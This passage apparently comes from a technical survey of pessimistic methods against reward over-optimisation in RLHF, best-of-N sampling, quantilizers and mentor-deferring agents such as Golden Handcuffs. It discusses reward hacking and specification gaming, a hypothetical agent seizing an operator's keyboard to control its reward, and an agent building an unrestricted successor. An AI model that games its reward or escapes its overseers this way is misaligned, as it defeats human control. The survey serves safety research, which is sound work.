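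The optimizer's curse in its simplest form can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for a higher score then always raises the expected true reward, but by less than the score suggests. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of score raises the expected true reward by half a point. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being larger among the unusual answers that hard optimisation finds. Pessimism can help with errors of that kind if there is some way to tell which scores are doubtful.

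### Combining several reward models

One possible indicator is disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order in which they received the data. Given scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for an answer, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

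$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2.$$

Using the mean score applies the greedy rule with a better estimate of the reward. Using the minimum score applies maximin over the five models. The last rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean, so it lowers a score only to the extent that the models disagree. A made-up example with $\lambda = 0.5$ shows the difference.

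| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, −0.2 | 1.60 | −0.2 | 1.19 |
| Q | 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |

The mean selects P, although the fifth model scores it very low. The other two rules select Q. If the fifth model is wrong and P is a good answer, selecting Q is a mistake. The minimum is especially prone to this mistake because a single low score can determine which answer it selects.

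Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a set-up like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-N sampling at up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The plain mean also improved the score, so some of the benefit comes from averaging rather than pessimism. With noisy labels, however, quality eventually declined as N grew under the mean but not under the two pessimistic rules.

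In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. They also tracked the disagreement among the five models during training on noisy labels. The variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, because the policy moved towards answers that only some of the models overrated, but it grew by only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. None of the rules can correct an error that all five models share.

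### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one principle. Suppose the developer's beliefs about an answer's reward form a distribution $p(r)$, and imagine an opponent who wants the answer to look bad. The opponent may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ but must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

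$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the opponent's best choice,

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\, e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which shifts probability towards low rewards. Since $\log (Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log Z$, the opponent pays $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta \log Z$. Adding the expected reward cancels the first term and leaves

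$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, distortion becomes free. The opponent puts all the probability on the lowest possible value, so $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to

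$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

If $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty equals the variance. A response with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.8 has an effective reward of $1.0 - 0.64 = 0.36$. A response with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 gets $0.8 - 0.01 = 0.79$. If the reference policy produces both equally often and training uses the same $\beta$ for its KL penalty, a policy trained on the means makes the first response 1.5 times as likely as the second, while one trained on the effective rewards makes the second 2.4 times as likely as the first.

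Hahami and colleagues present $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default that spares developers from tuning $\lambda$, which somewhat overstates the case. They acknowledge that the penalties for moving the policy and for distorting beliefs are separate quantities, but they set the two equal for simplicity. The normal formula can also be very inaccurate when $\beta$ is small. For answer P above, the exact and normal formulas give 1.06 and 1.19 at $\beta = 1$, but −0.04 and −2.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The value −2.5 is far below the lowest of the five scores, so no distribution over those scores could have so low a mean. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71 per cent.

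Flipping both signs produces an optimistic reward, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ in the normal case. The two responses then get 1.64 and 0.81, so the uncertain one wins. This version assumes that the probability of a response being "optimal" is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging that probability over an uncertain reward gives extra weight to the high values, because the exponential curve bends upwards. Hahami and colleagues describe the result as the Bayesian treatment of reward uncertainty, but the optimism comes from the exponential assumption. A developer who maximises expected reward minus the usual KL penalty, averaging over the same beliefs, ends up using the mean reward.

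### Why best-of-N selection gets worse

Best-of-N sampling needs no training, but it has the same problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the reference policy, and suppose all of the error is in a fraction $1/N$ of those answers. Each answer in that fraction can then have an error of $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, since $(\sqrt N\,\varepsilon)^2/N = \varepsilon^2$. A sample of N answers contains at least one of these answers about 63 per cent of the time, and if its score is too high, best-of-N will probably return it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible overestimate is 0.05 for a single answer and 0.5 for the best of 100. Testing the reward model on typical answers would not reveal the difference, since $\varepsilon$ is the same in both cases.

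Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theory of what sampling can achieve. They measure how well the reference policy covers a good policy $\pi^\star$ by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the average of the ratio whose largest value was $C^\star$ in the offline results. If $\pi^\star$ always gives one answer, which the reference policy gives 1 per cent of the time, $C$ is again 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, however many answers it samples, there is a problem on which the expected loss relative to $\pi^\star$ is at least

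$$\tfrac14 \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the unavoidable loss is 0.125 regardless of the number of samples. Reducing it requires a more accurate reward model or a better reference policy.

Best-of-N often falls short of that limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, its loss is at most about

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt N\,\varepsilon.$$

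The first term is the risk that the sample contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the over-optimisation just described. A developer can adjust only N, and improving one term worsens the other. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with a limit of order $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N nearly matches the limit when the *largest* ratio between $\pi^\star$ and the reference policy is small, which is a stricter condition than a small average ratio.

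### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs by letting N set only the amount of computation and adding a penalty to control caution. They use the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right] = \tfrac12\,(C^{\pi} - 1),$$

where $C^\pi$ is the coverage number for the policy $\pi$. The reason for this choice is a short inequality. If $\Delta(y)$ is the size of the reward model's error on answer $y$, then

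$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

So $C^\pi$ limits how far the reward model can overrate a policy, and the chi-squared penalty charges for $C^\pi$ directly.

The KL divergence can miss the same risk. For example, one policy might give half its probability to an answer that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 times, and otherwise copy the reference policy. Another might produce only a group of answers that make up 2 per cent of the reference policy's output, in their usual proportions. Both have a KL divergence of 3.9, but their chi-squared divergences are about 1,250 and 25. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the reward model could overrate the first policy by 0.5 but the second by only 0.07. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which reduces the effect of a very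 large ratio on a single answer.

The policy that maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this policy without any training:

1. Sample N answers from the reference policy and score them.
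2. Find the value of $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of N sampled answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. The highest possible score corresponds to a probability of 1.
4. Return the first answer accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose eight of ten sampled answers score 0.5, one scores 0.8 and one scores 1.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.48 and the weights are 0.2, 3.2 and 5.2. The target policy gives the top answer 52 per cent of the probability, the next one 32 per cent, and the other eight 2 per cent each. Best-of-N would always return the top answer, and a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ would give it 84 per cent.

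Weights that grow linearly also limit the damage from one inflated score. At $\beta = 0.1$, with scores between 0 and 1, the chi-squared policy can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with up to about 22,000 times for the KL policy.

With the right $\beta$, the algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) earlier obtained the same kind of guarantee by applying the chi-squared penalty during training. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know. For any fixed $\beta$, though, the algorithm's guarantee holds however large $N$ becomes. Accuracy can still fall as $N$ grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

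Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic algorithm with best-of-N on questions with checkable answers, using four reward models and 8,192 samples per question. The table shows each method's percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with the pessimistic algorithm first. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

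| Benchmark | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Pessimism does better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges don't overlap only for the smallest reward model on GSM8K. The setup also gives pessimism an advantage, because the experimenters picked the best $\beta$ but did not tune N. They attribute the small gaps to the answers being simply right or wrong, which makes the average and largest ratios equal for the best policy, a case where best-of-N already does well. They expect pessimism to have a bigger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

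### Lowering the doubtful scores

The chi-squared penalty, like the KL penalty, measures distance from the reference policy, so it can't separate reliable scores from doubtful ones among answers that are equally rare under that policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises the chi-squared penalty as too conservative for this reason. The alternative is to lower doubtful scores individually, as an ensemble does, but an ensemble requires keeping several large models in memory.

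Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. Let $e$ be the vector of activations just before the model's last layer, and let $M$ be a matrix that sums up those vectors over the training data. The uncertainty about an answer is proportional to

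$$\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

which is small when the training data contain many similar answers and large when they contain few.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply a similar estimate to best-of-N by ranking answers on a lower confidence bound. Their estimate also allows for some raters being more reliable than others. They prove that the expected loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of comparisons $n$. On 805 prompts, with another reward model as the judge, the pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons across several variants of best-of-N, but the gains were small. For plain best-of-N, the judge's average score was 299.8 with pessimism and 294.7 without at N = 40, and 249.7 and 244.3 at N = 128. Pessimism added about 2 per cent at each point and did almost nothing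 to stop the decline between them.

Zhang and colleagues use their estimate to judge the policy as a whole by its worst plausible reward function, as Zhu and colleagues do, and prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising answers one by one. Penalising each answer separately can combine the worst cases of several reward functions that could not all be true. Suppose one plausible reward function gives two answers 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The minimum for each answer is 0, but a policy that gives each answer half the time earns 0.5 on average whichever function is true.

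Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the search for a bad case into the reward model itself. They start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

$$\big[\, V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\big] + \beta\, \mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is best-of-N sampling with the current reward model $r$, $V_r$ is the average score under $r$, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the human comparisons. In each round, the algorithm uses $r$ to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers, then adjusts $r$ to reduce how far the picked answers' average score exceeds that of the reference policy's answers. The second term keeps the scores consistent with the comparisons, so an answer can keep a high score only where the comparisons support it.

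They tested this on text summarisation with 1-billion-parameter models. The table gives the win rate after reinforcement learning, which is how often another language model judged the trained model's summary better than one written by a human.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The right-hand column is strong evidence that the fine-tuning prevents reward hacking. The policy trained on the pessimistic rewards had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with about 10 for the penalised runs, so distance alone did not make the answers bad. But the best pessimistic result beats the ordinary method by only 0.6 points, so a KL penalty may make pessimism unnecessary. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty was worse than using either one alone.

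Pessimism had a clearer benefit in best-of-N sampling. At N = 64, the pessimistic reward model won 39.2 per cent of comparisons, while the ordinary one won 32.0 per cent. At N = 128, the lead narrowed to 36.8 against 34.2. A second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a quarter of the usual data. The full method scored 98.3 on it, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty.

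### Caution as the reverse of curiosity

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used prediction error to encourage exploration. They train one network to predict the output of another and give the agent a bonus wherever the prediction fails, because failure suggests that the situation is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* keeps the error and flips its sign. A small network $P$ learns to predict $T$, the activations at one layer of the reward model, on ordinary answers from the language model. When the system later chooses among N answers, it ranks them by

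$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels, and scoring an answer costs about as much as running the reward model again.

The experimenters trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers and OASST to score them. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

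| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K the combination gained 3.3 points over the reward model's best result and 9.6 points over its result at N = 512. When $T$ was a random network, as in a popular curiosity method, the best result at any penalty strength above zero was 78.7 per cent, slightly below the reward model alone. A more powerful predictor also did worse than a simple one, because it predicted unfamiliar answers too well to flag them.

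In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format for the final number. Some of the gain may therefore come from preferring answers in the expected format, which would help less on tasks where good answers vary more in form.

On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Choosing the most familiar-looking answer raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard from 1.7 to 22.1 per cent at N = 512, and adding the reward model's score back halved that accuracy. As with the offline agents that performed well on wrong rewards, the benefit comes from staying close to typical behaviour. This is good reason to distrust OASST on those problems, but weaker evidence that a developer can use lower confidence bounds to get useful guidance from a poor reward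 model.

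## The case for pessimism in unfamiliar situations

A penalty on unfamiliar answers can raise a language model's accuracy on mathematics problems by a few points. Some researchers give unfamiliarity much more weight. They argue that the most serious errors in a reward concern things its designers never saw and therefore never scored, so an agent should treat novelty itself as a reason to hold back. If no action looks safe enough, they think the agent should pass control to a fallback people already trust.

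### The written reward as evidence

Suppose a robot encounters lava for the first time, and its written reward worked well in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot should treat this reward as evidence of what the designer intended, and only for the kinds of environment the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those environments, as judged by the true reward.

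Suppose the reward for a path $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts the cells of each terrain on the path and $w$ lists the reward per cell. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average counts when a robot follows the written reward $\tilde w$ in training. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. No training path crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and the reward for lava drops out of the fraction. If the robot initially believed that lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10, regardless of what the other terrains were worth, it still believes this afterwards, whatever value the written reward gives lava.

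This uncertainty has no effect on a robot that maximises expected reward, because it plans with the average weights. If each step has a reward of −0.1, the average lava reward is zero and a shortcut across one lava cell saves four steps, the robot takes the shortcut to gain 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the path $\xi$ whose lowest reward under any of the samples is highest, $\max_\xi \min_i w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$. If any sampled lava reward is close to −10, the robot goes round the lava.

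Unlike a choice based on expected reward, a choice based on the worst case can depend on where zero is set. Suppose the robot measures the rewards of two actions relative to the second. The second is then worth 0 under every candidate reward. If the first is worse under any of them, its worst case is negative and the robot picks the second. Measuring relative to the first would usually reverse the choice. In the experiments, the best zero point was the average mix of terrain in training, which makes the robot default to behaving much as it did there.

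On test maps with 5 per cent lava, robots that planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another test, a new kind of cell gave a target-like reading on one sensor and a grass-like reading on the other, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both readings agreed. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot reasoned about reward.

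The robot avoids lava because lava is unknown, so it would also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. The inference also requires knowing the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen and the behaviour each would produce, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out. The designer of a grid world can supply these, but the developers of a general-purpose assistant have no such list.

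### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* chooses from a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, and needs no model of the designer. It ranks the actions by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of $D$'s probability, and draws at random from what remains, in proportion to each action's probability under $D$. At $q = 1$, it imitates $D$. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes the greedy rule restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under $D$. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

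Discarding all but a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes each surviving action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $Q$ is the resulting distribution and $c(a) \ge 0$ is a cost of action $a$ that the estimated reward omits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

Suppose one in 100,000 of the trusted actions would do hidden damage of 1,000, so the average hidden damage is 0.01. An action drawn from the top tenth does at most 0.1 damage on average, and one drawn from the top hundredth does at most 1. The greedy rule causes the full 1,000 if a damaging action has the highest score.

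*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other rule gives a better guarantee when the errors are hidden costs of this kind. If a strategy makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $D$ does, the whole hidden cost could lie on that action. If it uses an action that $D$ never takes, the possible loss has no limit, because that action doesn't affect $D$'s average. Best-of-N sampling has a similar guarantee with $N$ in place of $1/q$, since an answer can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ drawn, but this guarantee gives little protection at $N = 10{,}000$.

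The guarantee also requires one-sided errors. If the estimate can miss large benefits as well as large costs, the trusted distribution may have a good average only because the two offset each other, and the top fraction may include the costs but not the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot received reward for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$. It did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

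Long tasks are another difficulty because the bound covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of ten actions at $q = 0.1$, a sequence of actions can be up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for tasks with many steps and finitely many situations, assuming that costs at different steps are independent. For large neural networks, a comment published by the research group Forethought describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

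In practice, the trusted distribution is often a learned imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty towards a Bayesian imitator of a trusted policy cannot reliably control an advanced agent. This seems to be because an imitator trained on a year of someone's behaviour must still assign some probability to the person doing something new tomorrow. If it assigns an unprecedented plan a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence for adopting that plan with certainty is about 13.8. With a penalty of 0.1 points per unit of KL, this reduces the agent's reward by only 1.4 points. Cohen and colleagues propose a different principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which doubt about whether the person would take an action counts against it.

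### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to the agent's whole model of the world, including its rewards. Their agent has a set of world models, each with a probability that it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total probability, say 99 per cent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models:

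$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Two of the models might agree about all past data, but in one the reward is the number that an operator types at a keyboard, and in the other it is the operator's satisfaction. An agent that maximises expected reward could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent values seizing the keyboard no more than it would under the second model alone.

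Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a *mentor*, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. The agent defers to the mentor when even its best policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. It also draws a random guess about the world and the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if, under that guess, the mentor would do better by more than a random margin. As the agent learns, its value comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter do not prove how quickly either happens.

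The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as the deletion of a company's backups. Let $\mu_E$ be a "warning model" that copies the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be the probability the agent gives it at the start. Then

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

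The proof works because the warning model predicts exactly what the true model predicts until $E$ happens, so no observation before then changes the ratio of their probabilities. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the warning model stays in the set of models the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent takes an action with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor. Misleading data could still remove both models from the set, but the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$.

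Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But the set of models must include the true world and the warning model, and $\beta$ must be extremely high. If the warning model starts with a probability of one in a million, then for a 99 per cent guarantee the agent can ignore only models that together hold at most one hundred-millionth of the total probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model is probable by the time the agent takes over.

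### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar protection from an agent that maximises expected reward but has pessimistic beliefs. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent believes that a change could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

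At each time step $t$, the agent follows this procedure:

1. If a mentor is partway through a turn in control, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise the agent computes $V$, the expected discounted reward of its best policy, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 gives $V = 1$. If $V \le -1$, a mentor chooses this action.
3. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random and hands over control for the next $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is its only deliberate exploration.
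4. If no mentor is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.
5. The agent observes the result and updates its beliefs.

The threshold in the second step responds to small chances of disaster. If $p$ is the probability that every reward from now on will be $-L$, then

$$V \;\le\; (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p,$$

so a mentor takes over once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, if not before. For $L = 999$ that is 0.2 per cent. The designer's choice of $L$ is therefore also a choice of how heavily to weigh harm.

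The safety result requires a prior that covers every environment a computer program can simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these programs match all the data until a certain kind of event first occurs, then give a reward of $-L$ forever. When such an event first occurs, $p$ jumps, and the jump is largest for events with short descriptions.

The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, $V^{\text{GH}}$ the agent's true value and $V^\tau$ the true value of following mentor $\tau$ from the same point. The maximum covers all mentors with at least some fixed chance of selection, and the plus sign means that only shortfalls count. Then

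$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\max_\tau V^\tau(h_t) - V^{\text{GH}}(h_t)\Big)_+^2\right] = O\big(T^{2/3}\log T\big).$$

The total grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The theorem assumes that the prior gives the true environment positive probability and that true rewards are never negative. It compares the agent with a mentor who takes over in the agent's current situation, so the comparison leaves out opportunities that the agent's earlier actions destroyed.

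The safety theorem uses $K(E)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether $E$ has just happened. There is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C} \;\implies\; \text{the agent never causes } E \text{ before a mentor does.}$$

If the mentors would never cause $E$, the agent will not cause it either. This protection weakens once mentors have caused $E$ many times, which is sensible for events that are new but harmless.

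Guarding against more complicated catastrophes weakens the capability guarantee. Each extra bit in a catastrophe's description doubles the $L$ that the safety theorem requires, and the full capability bound contains a term that grows with $L^2$. With one mentor, $L = 1{,}000$ and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, that term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until about $10^{25}$ steps. The agent may learn far faster than the bound implies, but the theorems don't guarantee both useful performance and protection from complicated catastrophes within a realistic time.

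Exploration also becomes rare only slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, under the schedule in the third step, mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth timestep, 26 per cent around the billionth and 4 per cent around the trillionth.

### Objections and replies

These guarantees hold only if the agent has a safe mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that some such help is necessary because an agent in an unrestricted environment can't guarantee safety on its own. To be sure of eventually finding the best policy, it would have to try every sequence of actions, including irreversible ones. Their mentor only has to act safely, whereas some alternatives rely on an overseer who must recognise dangerous actions in order to block them. For example, an experienced system administrator might never run a particular dangerous chain of commands, yet fail to see the danger when a machine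 proposes it.

The harder problem is that a mentor takes over a situation that other policies helped to create, and a mentor who would never have caused an emergency may still handle it badly. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that researchers must study how feasible safe mentors are under these conditions. They also concede that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. According to MIRI, quantilizers partly address the same worry, because a quantilizer will rarely delegate to an unrestricted maximiser if the trusted distribution makes doing so very improbable.

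Neither agent is practical to compute. Exact calculation with the Golden Handcuffs prior is impossible, and Cohen and Hutter say their own agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models. They hope that approximations will preserve the results. Ebtekar and Cohen point to research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate this kind of prior, and to the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues as a sign that developers can train pessimism into a network. That reward model resisted reward hacking in text summarisation, but this is weak support because the safety proof needs a system that gives disaster a substantial probability whenever a new kind of event first occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen agree that the approach needs experiments.

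A low threshold for alarm could also stop useful work. Cohen and Hutter themselves mention an experimental study from 2003 in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good. Ebtekar and Cohen can reply that the alarms are limited in number. The expected number of steps on which $V$ falls to −1 or below, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

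where $w_\mu$ is the prior probability of the true environment. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 100-bit environment, that is about 7 million steps. But this limits how often the agent stops, and says nothing about the value of what it gives up. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if an achievement is simple to describe and beyond every mentor, the agent will not reach it either. They suggest more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these are safe.

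Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about ordinary improvements. They say people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent likely to be real, and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use those patterns. In their one proved example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives ½, and the agent learns to favour the better action at any level of pessimism. Both actions are familiar, so the example doesn't show how much reward the agent loses by avoiding new ones.

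### Worst-case planning over sets of environments

Both agents assume that one of their models is exactly true. Some older work on robust planning allows for errors by considering every environment within some tolerance of an estimate. Cohen and Hutter object that this requires approximate knowledge of how every situation develops, including the failures the agent is supposed to avoid.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study models that describe the world only in part. A hypothesis might hold that a delivery route takes between 10 and 30 minutes on average, and leave everything else open. Formally, it assigns each action $x$ a set $h(x)$ of possible outcome distributions, and an opponent may choose a different member of the set in every round. The value of an action is its worst expected reward over the set, and the learner does not know which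 hypothesis is true. Its regret, summed over $T$ rounds, is the gap between its rewards and $T$ times the best guaranteed value,

$$\max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}].$$

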